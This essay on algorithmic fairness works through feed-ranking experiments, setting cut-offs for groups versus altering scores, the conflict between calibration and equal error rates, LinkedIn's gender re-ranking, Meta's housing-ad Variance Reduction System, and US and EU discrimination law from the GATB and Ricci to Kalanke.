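The experiment does not show that anyone at X intended this effect. An algorithm optimized only for engagement might have had the same effect, and would then be policy-neutral by the test of intention while still changing its users' politics. The effect also lasted, so a company cannot always wait to see what harm a ranking does and then undo it.

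These results do not hold for every platform or attitude. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in hostility between parties, which Piccardi's team had changed. During the 2020 election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave more than 40,000 Facebook and Instagram users either the usual feed or a chronological one. After three months, they found no significant difference in polarisation or political knowledge. But as Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024, Facebook was also taking emergency measures against misinformation around that election, so its usual feed included some correction. Part of the difference from Piccardi's results may arise because replacing a whole ranking changes many things at once, whereas Piccardi's team moved one kind of post.

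Nearly all the participants in these feed experiments were American, so the results provide little evidence about imposing values on other countries. None of the studies measured whether a correction makes the public less aware of a social problem or makes the data less useful to researchers. They also can't settle who should decide whether to make a correction. Piccardi's participants had agreed to let researchers rearrange their feeds. X would need some other justification for doing the same to all its users, even if everyone liked the effect.

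## Choosing where a fairness preference enters: the score, the cut-off or the display

Piccardi's team rearranged posts after X's software had ranked them, because they had no access to the software. A company that owns the whole system can also act earlier, by changing the model's training data, the model, or the cut-off that turns scores into decisions. For decisions such as hiring and college admissions, there is a strong argument for changing only the cut-off.

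### Seventy places and two groups

For example, a training programme might have 70 places and 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups. A model estimates each applicant's chance of finishing the course, and its estimates are correct on average in both groups.

| Chance of finishing | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 50 |

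If the managers care only about how many people finish, they will set one cut-off and take everyone with a 0.8 chance of finishing. Group A gets 50 places and group B gets 20, and the managers can expect 70 × 0.8 = 56 people to finish.

If they also want each group to have half the places, they can keep the scores and take the best 35 from each group. All 35 from group A have a chance of 0.8, so 28 should finish. Of the 35 from group B, 20 have a chance of 0.8 and 15 have a chance of 0.6, so 16 + 9 = 25 should finish, for a total of 53. Those last 15 places would otherwise go to people from group A with a chance of 0.8, so the equal split lowers the expected number of finishers by 15 × 0.2 = 3.

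The managers could instead degrade the score until all applicants look alike, and then draw 35 from each group by lot. The average chance of finishing is 0.66 in group A and 0.54 in group B, so they can expect (35 × 0.66) + (35 × 0.54) = 42 finishers. The groups get the same number of places as before, but equality now reduces the expected number of finishers by 14 instead of three.

Milder ways of degrading a score have the same drawback as a lottery. If the developers delete the fact that separates the 0.8 applicants from the 0.6 applicants, the managers have to draw 70 names from a merged band of 130. Group B then gets about 27 places, and about 49.5 people finish. With separate cut-offs, the managers could have given group B the same 27 places and expected 54.6 finishers.

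### The separation result

In 2018 Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan argued that, in general, someone who cares about equity should still build the most accurate predictor available and express that preference only through the cut-offs. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020), Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues proved a version of this claim that also covers faulty records.

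The proof works by swapping applicants within a group. Once the managers have decided how many places each group will get, the only thing left to improve is the expected number of finishers. If they have picked someone with a 0.4 chance of finishing over someone from the same group with a 0.6 chance, swapping the two raises that number by 0.2 without changing how many places each group gets. They can repeat this until they have picked the applicants with the best chances in each group, which is the same as setting a cut-off for each group and drawing lots among those who tie at it.

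The rest of the proof relies on the fact that managers with a detailed score can always ignore a detail and make the same selection they would have made without it, while managers who lack the detail cannot make selections that depend on it. The most accurate score is therefore the best starting point, however many places they decide to give each group.

Rambachan and colleagues express the preference as a weight, ψ, on good outcomes in each group, and look for the selection with the largest weighted total. An applicant from group *g* with a chance *p* gets a place when

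ψ_g × p > c, or equivalently p > c / ψ_g

where *c* depends on how many places there are. A larger weight lowers the group's cut-off and leaves *p* as it was.

Weights can have abrupt effects. If the managers give group B a weight of 1.2 and group A a weight of 1, nothing changes, because 1.2 × 0.6 is 0.72, still below 0.8. A weight of 1.5 raises 0.6 to 0.9, so everyone in group B with a chance of 0.6 or more gets in ahead of group A. Group B then has 50 places, group A has 20, and the expected number of finishers falls to 50. Managers who want 35 from each group care about the make-up of the class as well as its results. Neither model changes the score, but the 2018 model allows for that kind of preference, whereas in the later one only the results count.

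The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The decision is a selection, in which a limited number of people get something and the others do not.
- The same body builds the model and makes the decisions, and it wants what society wants.
- Everyone agrees which outcome matters.
- The score affects people only through the decision.
- The decision-maker may use group membership, both to predict and to set cut-offs. The law often forbids this, and Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Neutrality Fallacy*, conclude that EU courts would probably reject a fairness intervention that they regarded as a quota.

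Tene and Polonetsky also want companies to leave the computed result unchanged and respond to it separately, but their reasons are honesty and the limits of corporate authority. The separation result adds a practical reason, because this approach reaches the same amount of equality with less sacrifice. But it also means that the most accurate score may use race or sex as a predictor, which Tene and Polonetsky might not welcome and many applicants would not expect of a neutral algorithm.

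### The test on student data

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) reports a test of the argument using data from a federal survey that followed a nationally representative group of American students from eighth grade, in 1988, into their mid-twenties. The researchers limited the sample to 4,274 white and 469 black students who had attended a four-year college. They used information about high school, including tests in four subjects, to predict which students would have a college grade average below 2.75, and then simulated admissions.

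The researchers compared three models. One used race as a predictor and one left it out. For the third, they first adjusted the data so that black and white students had the same average on every predictor. With each model they ranked the two groups separately, so that they could choose any mix of students and see how it affected grades.

When the share of admitted students with low grades was held at 14%, the class was 7% black under the race-blind model, 11% under the model with adjusted data, and 19% under the model that used race. Black students made up about 10% of the sample. So the race-blind model, which many people would think the fairest, admitted the fewest black students for a given standard of grades.

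High-school results predicted college grades differently for black and white students. A model that leaves out race has to assume one relationship for everyone, and that relationship mostly reflects the larger group. The race-blind model ranked some students among the most likely to get low grades, while the race-aware model put the same students in the tenth of the sample at lowest risk.

In the paper's invented example of this, a firm predicts future sales from past sales and managers' ratings. The ratings are informative about men, but the managers give every woman the lowest mark. A model without information about sex has to interpret a low rating the same way for everyone, so it underestimates the women's sales. With that information and enough data, the model will use the ratings for men and disregard them for women. Stanford Law School's *Rethinking Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes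 a real case in medicine. At a given age and body mass index, patients who identify as Asian have higher rates of diabetes than others, so a screening model that leaves out race will fail to refer some of them for tests.

The student test was a simulation that included only 469 black students, all of whom had got into college. It provides little evidence about applicants whom colleges turn away, because nobody observes their college grades. But the finding has some support from practice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a highly selective American college whose algorithms rank applicants. Earlier work there found that removing race from the data made the top-ranked group less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit, and made the results more arbitrary for most applicants. Those algorithms predict whether the college would have admitted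 someone in the past, so they may reproduce the preferences of earlier admissions officers.

### Rudner and Jeffrey

Philosophers of science disagreed about the same division of labour in the 1950s. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that accepting a hypothesis always requires a value judgement. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

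Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave other people to act on it. The same hypothesis may bear on many decisions, and a mistake may be disastrous in one and trivial in another, so no single standard of acceptance would suit them all.

A developer who reports a score of 0.6 and lets the managers choose the cut-off follows Jeffrey's recommendation. Another programme with 150 places could use the same scores with a lower cut-off. Without a division of work like this, every change in the managers' priorities would require a new model.

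Rudner had anticipated the reply. He said that to report a probability of 0.6, a scientist has to accept the hypothesis that it is 0.6. Developers have to make similar judgements in practice. Only 20 applicants in group B have the top score, and the developers must decide whether past records include enough similar people to trust it. They must also decide whether a trainee who finishes a year late counts as having finished. Jeffrey's division can keep the managers' views about equity out of the score, but not the developers' judgements about evidence and definitions.

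### Where separation fails

A biased target is the most serious difficulty. Rambachan and colleagues argue that even faulty records are worth using if they contain some information about the outcome that matters. In their approach, the decision-maker predicts the recorded outcome as accurately as possible, then corrects the predictions for the fault before applying cut-offs. The correction requires beliefs about how the recorded outcome relates to the one that matters, and the decision-maker cannot get those beliefs from the records.

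Cut-offs can compensate for some measurement bias but not all of it. For example, the training programme might record everyone who switched to its evening course as a dropout. Suppose ten applicants in group B have young children and scores of 0.4, although their real chance of finishing is 0.8. A cut-off of 0.6 for group B excludes all ten. A cut-off of 0.4 makes them eligible, along with 40 others who have the same score but whose chances really are low. Lowering a cut-off helps when a faulty record has reduced everybody's score by the same amount, but it can't correct the order of applicants within a group. The developers have to change the target or add information about evening students to do that.

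More information can also make predictions worse when the target is biased. Stanford Law School reports that adding defendants' ZIP codes improved an algorithm's predictions of re-arrest but worsened its predictions of new crimes.

People may also disagree about the outcome itself. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, objects that most definitions of fairness encode the interests of the decision-maker, such as profit, rather than those of disadvantaged groups. The training example is open to this objection because it counts finishers, as a programme's funders might, and ignores how much each person gains. An applicant with a 0.4 chance of finishing might gain a career from the course, while one with a 0.8 chance might have found a good job anyway. Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume agreement about the outcome, and cite the hospital software that predicted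 costs as a case without such agreement.

A ranking may have no cut-off to move. Every page that matches a search is somewhere on the list, and the reader decides where to stop. The benefit is a page's position, so a fairness preference has to affect the order. Keeping the score separate from the preference is still useful, because developers can use the accurate score to order the people within each group, as LinkedIn did.

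Another problem is that people may treat a score as a verdict. If the programme passes its scores to the trainers, they may expect little of someone marked 0.4 and give that person less help. Changing the cut-off gets the applicant a place but leaves the score on file. The managers can prevent this by giving the trainers only a list of names. Whoever sets the cut-off has less control where the score is used as advice to someone else. At the selective college, admissions staff make the final decisions and consider essays, recommendation letters and applicants' circumstances as well as the scores, so different cut-offs for the ranking would not oblige them to admit anyone.

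Adjusting the scores such decision-makers see isn't a reliable alternative. Rambachan and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Bo Cowgill and Megan Stevenson, who showed that decision-makers may reasonably ignore predictions they know have been manipulated. An adjustment meant to help a group could then deprive staff of a useful prediction without helping anyone.

The people who set the cut-offs may themselves discriminate. When employers decide without algorithms, a regulator who lets them use more facts about applicants also gives prejudiced employers more ways to screen out a group. Rambachan and colleagues conclude that full disclosure of the data, training procedure and decision rule would remove this dilemma. The regulator could see which facts predict good work, allow all of them, and require employers with the same predictions to follow the same rule. But in their model, the regulator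 wants only to end discrimination, and applicants with the same relevant characteristics do equally well on average whatever their group. A regulator who doubted the employers' definition of good work would get less from the disclosure.

### Why equal error rates and calibrated scores conflict

Many computer scientists have instead required the predictions themselves to satisfy a definition of fairness, but some of the most popular definitions cannot be satisfied at the same time.

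A score is *calibrated* if it means the same thing in each group, so that 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 finish, whether they are in group A or group B. The scores in the training example are calibrated. But the groups have different base rates, since 66 people in group A would finish if they had the chance and only 54 in group B would.

A single cut-off treats people with the same score alike, but its mistakes are spread unevenly between the groups. Among people who would finish, 40 of 66 in group A get a place (61%), compared with only 16 of 54 in group B (30%). Giving a place to someone who then drops out is more common in group A, where it happens with 10 of 34 potential dropouts (29%), compared with 4 of 46 in group B (9%).

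The managers can bring the error rates close together by taking 37 people from group A and 33 from group B, but a selected applicant from group B is then less likely to finish than one from group A.

| Method | Places for A and B | Expected finishers | Share of potential finishers who get a place, A and B | Share of selected people who finish, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 50 and 20 | 56 | 61% and 30% | 80% and 80% |
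| Nearly equal error rates | 37 and 33 | 53.4 | 45% and 44% | 80% and 72% |
| Best 35 from each group | 35 and 35 | 53 | 42% and 46% | 80% and 71% |
| Lottery in each group | 35 and 35 | 42 | 35% and 35% | 66% and 54% |

The lottery makes the error rates exactly equal, because everybody has a 35% chance of a place whether or not they would finish. But it treats all applicants as if they scored 0.6. That score is not calibrated, because it is too low for group A and too high for group B. The lottery is also the worst method for the potential finishers in both groups who lose places to people less likely to finish.

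A better model would not remove the conflict unless it were perfect. Say that a calibrated score averages *x* among the finishers in both groups and *y* among the non-finishers in both groups, so that its errors are equally large in each. The average of a calibrated score in a group has to equal the group's base rate, which gives

0.66x + 0.34y = 0.66

0.54x + 0.46y = 0.54

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.12x − 0.12y = 0.12, so x − y = 1. Since a score lies between 0 and 1, x must be 1 and y must be 0. The model would have to predict with certainty, and correctly, who will finish. If the two base rates were equal, the equations would be the same and other solutions would be possible.

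ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants, and its maker replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be true, because an imperfect program usually cannot meet both standards when the groups have different re-arrest rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published a general proof of this in 2017, and Alexandra Chouldechova published a related one the same year.

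The conflict is less of a barrier for someone who follows the separation result, since the second row of the table keeps the calibrated scores and changes only the cut-offs. The managers give up a single standard for everyone, and they can see that they have done so. Sharad Goel takes a different view in an abstract in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel’s two talks at Columbia next week)*. He argues that treating people with similar risks alike often fits policy aims well, even though it typically violates popular mathematical definitions of fairness. He adds that the hard part is defining and measuring the target carefully.

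Arithmetic cannot settle which standard is right. People who would finish if given a place have good reason to care about their chance of getting one, and funders have good reason to care how many of the people they pay for will finish. What happens to those who drop out also matters. Giving each group 35 places raises the expected number of group B dropouts from 4 to 10. If dropouts left with a debt, the managers could harm some of the people they wanted to help. Rambachan and colleagues recommend first deciding how much such consequences matter, then deriving the decision rule from that.

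### Comparing the four places

Changing the data or the model is the right remedy when the score is wrong. If the records misclassify evening students, the developers should correct them, and no choice of cut-off is a good substitute. When the score is right, changing the data or the model is a poor way to favour a group, because the preference becomes part of every prediction. The managers cannot easily tell how large it is or what they lose by it, and they have to retrain the model to change it. In the student test, adjusting the data produced a more diverse class than leaving out race, but a much less diverse one than using an accurate score with separate rankings.

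Deleting a group label also doesn't guarantee that a model stops using the information. In a segregated city, a neighbourhood or school can stand in for race. Developers who want to remove every trace of group membership will have to delete many facts that also help predict the outcome. If they deleted every predictive fact, the model would do no better than a lottery.

Managers can write down a cut-off, work out its effect and change it quickly. In the training example, they can calculate that each of the first 50 extra places for group B means 0.2 fewer finishers. Each one after that means 0.4 fewer, because they would have to start taking people with scores of 0.4. But they need to know each applicant's group and have legal permission to use that information.

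Changing the display makes sense when someone else makes the final choice. It also requires group information, and its effect depends on how people respond to what they see. LinkedIn has intervened at this stage by reordering a list, and Meta by changing the bids that determine who sees an advertisement.

### LinkedIn's re-ranking of candidates

Recruiters pay LinkedIn to search its members for people who might fill a job. The software finds everyone who matches the search and ranks them with models that estimate how likely a successful hire is. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn then *re-ranks* this list so that men and women appear in about the same proportions as among all the candidates who match.

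The rule applies at every position. If 40% of the matching candidates are women, the first *k* names must include at least 0.4 × *k* women, rounded down, and the equivalent number of men. The software fills the list from the top. When a gender is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to the highest-scoring remaining person of that gender. Otherwise it goes to the highest-scoring person whose gender has not reached its maximum, which is the same calculation rounded up. With invented scores, the first five places might change like this:

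| Position | By score alone | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 0.95 | Man, 0.95 |
| 2 | Man, 0.93 | Man, 0.93 |
| 3 | Man, 0.91 | Woman, 0.89 |
| 4 | Man, 0.90 | Man, 0.91 |
| 5 | Woman, 0.89 | Woman, 0.85 |

The third place goes to a woman because 0.4 × 3 is 1.2, and the fifth because 0.4 × 5 is 2. Within each gender, the order still follows the score. This adapts the separation result to a list, in effect setting a new pair of cut-offs at every position.

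LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom, chosen at random, saw re-ranked lists. The share of searches that met the minimum at every position rose from 33% to 95%. Geyik and colleagues also measured *skew*, the natural logarithm of a gender's share of the top 100 divided by its share of the matching candidates. For the less well represented gender, average skew went from −0.259 to −0.011, which means it rose from roughly 77% of its proportionate share to 99%. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates answered positively changed significantly. LinkedIn then extended re-ranking to all users of the product worldwide, and it was still in place when Geyik and colleagues published their account in 2019.

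The test is good evidence that LinkedIn could change the order without reducing recruiters' activity. The published results don't show whether women received more messages, or whether anyone got a job they would not otherwise have got. The benchmark is also limited because it compares the list with the people who match the recruiter's search terms. If a recruiter asks for ten years' experience in a field that has only recently begun to hire women, re-ranking will reproduce a mostly male pool.

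Geyik and colleagues had practical reasons for making re-ranking the last step. The same step works with any model, so engineers can improve the model without redesigning the correction. LinkedIn also applies other rules after scoring, such as removing candidates who already work at the recruiter's company, and these could upset a balance that the developers had built in earlier. Adding a separate component was also easier than finding every fact in the training data that might reveal gender. They still regard work on data and models as a complement to re-ranking, which they call a "fail-safe".

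LinkedIn's researchers openly treat the target as a choice of values. Their algorithm accepts any target proportions, and they write that ethical, social and legal considerations should guide the choice. Another company could use the same code to apply a different idea of fairness, for example by matching the gender balance of all candidates, whether or not they fit the search. LinkedIn used the gender balance of the candidates who matched the search because it wanted to widen economic opportunity, its customers wanted diverse candidates, and the rule was simple to explain. That choice makes the re-ranking policy-directed. If the aim is to show the candidates most likely to be hired first, moving a candidate with a score of 0.89 above one with 0.91 also overrides that aim, unless the scores are too imprecise for the difference to mean anything, in which case gender supplements the aim. The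 number of positive answers did not change, which fits the second reading but does not prove it.

Gender has few categories, which made the task easier. In simulations, the method LinkedIn chose always met its minimums with two or three groups but missed them more often as the number of groups grew, for example when the researchers combined gender with age. Other versions met the minimums more often but ranked lower-scoring candidates higher. So a company that has chosen its proportions may still have to decide how strictly to enforce them.

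### Meta's adjustment of housing ads

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging in part that its algorithms relied on protected characteristics when choosing which Facebook users saw housing ads. The parties settled within days. According to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act at the time, stopped using one of its targeting tools for housing ads, and agreed to develop a Variance Reduction System. Meta later also applied the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require.

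An advertiser can choose a perfectly balanced audience and still reach mostly one group. Each time a user opens the app, the ads aimed at that user compete in an auction, and Meta calculates

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. If the software predicts that men will click on a housing ad more often than women, the ad will win more auctions for men, although the advertiser never asked for this.

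The new system multiplies the bid. For example, a housing ad with a bid of 10, an action rate of 0.02 for a certain woman, and a quality score of 0.05 has a total value of 0.25 and loses to a rival worth 0.30. Multiplying the bid by 1.3 raises the ad's total value to 0.31, and it wins. The predicted action rate stays at 0.02, so Meta, like LinkedIn, left the score unchanged.

To decide when to adjust, Meta compares two distributions. The first is each group's share of all recent ad impressions (single showings of any ad) among users who fit the advertiser's criteria. The second is each group's share of the impressions of this particular ad. The settlement defines the *variance* as half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. If women make up half of the first distribution but only 40% of the second, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Meta takes gender from users'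 profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. The module that raises or lowers bids uses the overall measurement and does not receive an individual's race or gender.

The settlement requires most housing ads to come close to balance. Among those with at least 1,000 impressions, the variance must be no more than 10% by gender for 91.7% of ads and by estimated race for 81%. An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checked Meta's figures every four months. Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, subject to the government's consent, and supplied the totals it worked from.

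Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) reported the first independent test in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They bought pairs of identical real-world ads and ran one ad in each pair with the system and the other without it. The system reduced variance, but the ads it adjusted cost the advertiser more per person reached, so fewer different people saw the opportunity for a fixed budget.

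They also found three ways in which Meta could meet the targets without helping anyone much:

- The targets count impressions and not people, so showing an ad repeatedly to the same women improves the balance.
- Each ad counts once, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million, so Meta could concentrate on small advertisers and leave the largest campaigns alone.
- Meta could reduce delivery to the group that sees more. If an ad has 6,000 impressions among men and 4,000 among women, cutting the first figure to 4,000 removes the variance, and no woman has gained.

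These are weaknesses in the settlement's terms and don't prove that Meta exploited them. The last resembles the lottery in the training example because both create equality partly by making some people worse off.

The higher cost was also avoidable. Imana and colleagues tried a simpler method, splitting an ad's budget between groups. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less. The extra cost therefore came from how Meta built its correction. A regulator looking only at the variance figures would not have discovered this, and the reviewer received no information about costs.

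*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the system was still operating on every ad that its advertiser labelled as housing, employment or credit. The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, Meta can now change or drop the system without breaking the settlement, though the Fair Housing Act still applies. Advertisers might not notice, because Meta has never told them what multiplier it applied to their bids or how much the adjustment cost them.

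## Telling the repair of an error from a preference for a group: discrimination law

Meta adjusted its housing ads because a settlement required it to. Most employers and lenders are under no such obligation, and if they adjust results by race or sex to comply with discrimination law, they may break it. The law generally lets them repair an error that disadvantages a group, but strictly limits how far they may favour the group for its own sake. Officials and judges were arguing about how to tell the two apart long before anyone trained a model on job applications, and one of their hardest cases concerned a paper test.

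### Ranks within racial groups

The US Employment Service developed the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) in the 1940s to measure nine aptitudes, from verbal ability to manual dexterity. State employment offices used it to choose which job-seekers to refer to employers, and in the 1980s the service promoted it for nearly every kind of job. Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average than white applicants, so offices that referred the highest scorers first would have referred few Black or Hispanic applicants. The service therefore had offices rank each applicant only against members of the same group.

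An office first combined an applicant's aptitude scores, using weights that depended on the type of job. It then used a table to convert the total to a percentile within the applicant's group (black, Hispanic or "other"), meaning the percentage of that group with a lower total. Suppose that totals average 300 among white applicants and 260 among black applicants, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 in both groups. A total of 300 puts a white applicant at the 50th percentile and a black applicant at the 84th. A white applicant needs 340 to reach the 84th. Without the conversion, a cut-off that admits the top 20% of white applicants admits only about 3% of black applicants.

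In 1986 William Bradford Reynolds, who ran the Justice Department's civil rights division, objected that the conversion discriminated against white applicants. The government asked the National Research Council, which advises it on scientific questions, to study the test. *Fairness in Employment Testing*, the 1989 report by the council's committee, found that GATB scores correlated only modestly with supervisors' ratings, at about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. It also found that the test did not generally underestimate black workers, whose ratings were similar to or slightly lower than those of white workers with the same scores.

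The committee nevertheless recommended that offices keep adjusting scores. Its reason concerned applicants who would do the job well, and a simplified calculation shows how it works. Measure test scores and job performance in standard deviations. Let the correlation between them be *r* in both groups, let the groups' average test scores differ by 1, and let the same score predict the same performance in both. Average performance then differs by only *r*. If we now compare workers from the two groups who perform *equally well*, their test scores still differ on average by

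1 − r²

With *r* at 0.3, that is 0.91, nearly the whole original gap. With *r* at 0.9 it would be 0.19, and with a perfect test it would be zero. Good workers from the lower-scoring group therefore fail a weak test much more often than equally good workers from the other group. The committee regarded this as a scientific reason to adjust the scores, so that able workers would have the same chance of a referral whatever their group.

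Reynolds's side could reply that two applicants with the same raw score had the same expected performance, yet the office ranked one higher because of race. Both descriptions are correct. They apply the two standards, equal error rates and calibrated scores, that conflicted in the training programme with 70 places. The conversion compensated for a real weakness in the test, but it was closer to a preference than to a repair because it did not make any prediction more accurate, as a better test would have done. This conclusion is uncertain, because the finding that the test did not underestimate black workers relied on supervisors' ratings. If the supervisors were prejudiced, the test may have underestimated black workers after all.

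Congress rejected the committee's recommendation. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to "adjust the scores of, use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter the results" of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. That rules out ranks within groups and the separate cut-offs that the separation result supports. It is not settled whether software that scores job applications counts as an employment-related test, but an employer would take a considerable risk by assuming it does not.

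In 1991, the same act also strengthened the rule against *disparate impact* by writing it into Title VII, the main federal law on discrimination at work. Disparate impact means using a practice that shuts out one group much more than others, whereas *disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact can be unlawful even if nobody intended it, unless the employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the employer can lose by refusing an equally good alternative with less impact. An employer may therefore have to give up a test that excludes a group without good reason, but may not keep the test by changing the scores.

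### The New Haven firefighters

An employer who notices the impact late can risk breaking one rule by trying to obey the other. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave written and oral exams to firefighters who wanted promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white firefighters passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 black firefighters (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic firefighters (20%). All ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were white. The city feared a claim of disparate impact, so it discarded the results and promoted nobody. It was then sued by a group of firefighters who had passed, all but one of them white.

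In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. It held that discarding results because of the race of those who passed is disparate treatment. An employer may discard them for that reason only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case, and a difference in pass rates is not enough by itself. The city would have needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact.

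One alternative was to change the weights, which a contract with the union set at 60% for the written exam and 40% for the oral exam. Weights of 30% and 70% would have brought black candidates into contention. Changing the weights can reorder candidates, much as changing the weights for aboutness and salience can reorder results in a search engine. Someone with 90 in the written exam and 70 in the oral beats someone with 75 and 85 by 82 to 79 under the first weights, but loses by 76 to 82 under the second. The majority found no evidence that the second weights were an equally valid way to choose officers. It added that changing the weights after the exam might have broken the 1991 ban on altering results.

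Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, thought the city had good reason to doubt that a mostly written exam could identify people fit to command at a fire. If she was right, weighting the exam differently would have repaired an error. The majority expressly allowed employers to consider, while designing a test, how to make it fair to every group. Weights that the city could lawfully have chosen in advance could therefore be unlawful once it had seen who would lose.

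### Kim's distinction

The law professor Pauline Kim has applied this reasoning to software. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), Kim read *Ricci* narrowly, as a case about taking something away from identifiable people because of race. Developers who find a bias in a model and revise it for future applicants take nothing away from anyone in this sense, since nobody has a right to the old model's predictions. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Kim added that many steps that take race into account are not affirmative action at all, because affirmative action departs from a fair process to favour a group, and if the original model was unfair, there was no fair process to depart from.

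Developers can, for instance, use group membership when they train a model but not when they score people. If the training data include few black workers, they can count each of those workers' records twice, so that errors on them carry more weight in training. Weerts and colleagues quote Kim's conclusion that such methods amount to "removing bias from processes that would otherwise be unfair". They point out that the method need not harm the other group, because a model can sometimes become more accurate for one group without becoming less accurate for the other.

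Oversampling a group can also introduce a new error. Suppose a sample contains 100 women, 10 of whom have a certain cancer, and 100 men, 2 of whom have it. The true rate in the sample is 12 in 200, or 6%. If the developers count every woman twice, the rate in the training data becomes 22 in 300, or 7.3%, and the model will tend to overestimate risk unless they correct for this. Whatever the developers intended, Kim's argument protects them only if there was a bias to remove and the change removed it.

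### Ties and exceptions in EU law

European judges drew a similar line from a different starting point. EU law forbids *direct discrimination* (less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic) and *indirect discrimination*, which resembles disparate impact. It permits member states to adopt positive action but generally does not require it. The Court of Justice of the European Union has readily accepted some measures, such as reserving training places for women, but has been much stricter about preferences in appointments. Weerts and colleagues trace its position on these preferences through three cases.

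In *Kalanke* (1995), Mr Kalanke and a woman were equally qualified candidates for section manager in the public service of Bremen, Germany. She got the job under a rule that preferred women where they were under-represented at that pay level. The European Court of Justice ruled for Mr Kalanke because this gave women "absolute and unconditional priority". In *Marschall* (1997), another German policy also preferred women among equally qualified candidates, but made an exception if reasons specific to an individual man tilted the balance in his favour. The Court accepted the policy because of this exception, which lawyers call a saving clause. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule under which a university could appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

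Together, the cases allow a preference to break a tie, provided that someone has assessed each candidate and can decide against the preference. This rule is hard to apply to scores. Weerts and colleagues imagine a model that scores a woman 0.90 and a man 0.92, and ask whether hiring her would be positive action. If the scores measure qualification exactly, he is better qualified and *Abrahamsson* applies. But a difference in the second decimal place may mean very little. Weerts and colleagues suggest that an employer might treat candidates as equally qualified if their scores differ by no more than 0.05, and prefer the under-represented group within that range.

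The employer has to decide where each tie range begins, because candidates with scores of 0.90 and 0.94 are tied, as are those with 0.94 and 0.98, but those with 0.90 and 0.98 are not. The employer also has to justify the width of the range. A defensible method is to retrain the model many times on random samples of the same records and count how often two candidates change places. If those with 0.90 and 0.92 change places in nearly half of the trials, their scores are not a reliable basis for ranking one above the other. An employer that instead widens the range until it includes enough women has set a quota, even if it describes the candidates as tied.

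Even a well-founded range does not make an automatic preference lawful. Software that picks the woman in every tie applies the rule rejected in *Kalanke*, so a person must be able to decide otherwise and must actually consider doing so. The training programme's equal split would probably fail before that question arose, because it passes over people with a 0.8 chance of finishing in favour of people with a 0.6 chance. LinkedIn's re-ranking is harder to judge. In the example, each woman who moved up was within 0.05 of the man she displaced, and recruiters still made the choice, but the software applied the preference automatically, without regard to anyone's circumstances.

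### Three assumptions of neutrality

Weerts and colleagues argue that many fairness interventions are not positive action. If all of them were, few would be lawful under these rules. They also argue that people mistake the repair of an error for a preference for a group because they assume that the data, the predictions or the decision rule were neutral before the intervention.

One example of biased data is a model trained on past hiring decisions. A recruiter may be slower to see ambition or self-confidence in a woman, so the decisions are a biased measure of her qualifications. The argument is that if a recruiter's prejudice is unlawful, a model that reproduces it should be too, and that ignoring sex would leave men with an unearned advantage. Correcting for the prejudice prevents discrimination without giving women preference. The same reasoning covers the hospital software that predicted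 medical bills instead of illness.

They argue that making selection rates equal is usually a poor way to repair biased records, because it does not identify the people who were misjudged. It also assumes that prejudice explains the whole difference between the groups, when unequal schooling or experience may explain some of it. The correction may then exceed the error and become positive action. They prefer choosing a better target or, failing that, explicitly estimating how the recorded outcome differs from the real one.

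The assumption about predictions fails when a model is less accurate for one group. Heart disease can present differently in women, and a model trained mainly on data from men may miss it. Adding the patient's sex to the model can correct this without harming men. But accuracy is not always a sufficient defence in Europe. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court ruled that insurers may not use sex as a stand-in for life expectancy or driving behaviour when setting premiums, although sex helps predict both. Weerts and colleagues would expect a similar objection to a model that adds points for group membership without a causal reason, even if the result is more accurate.

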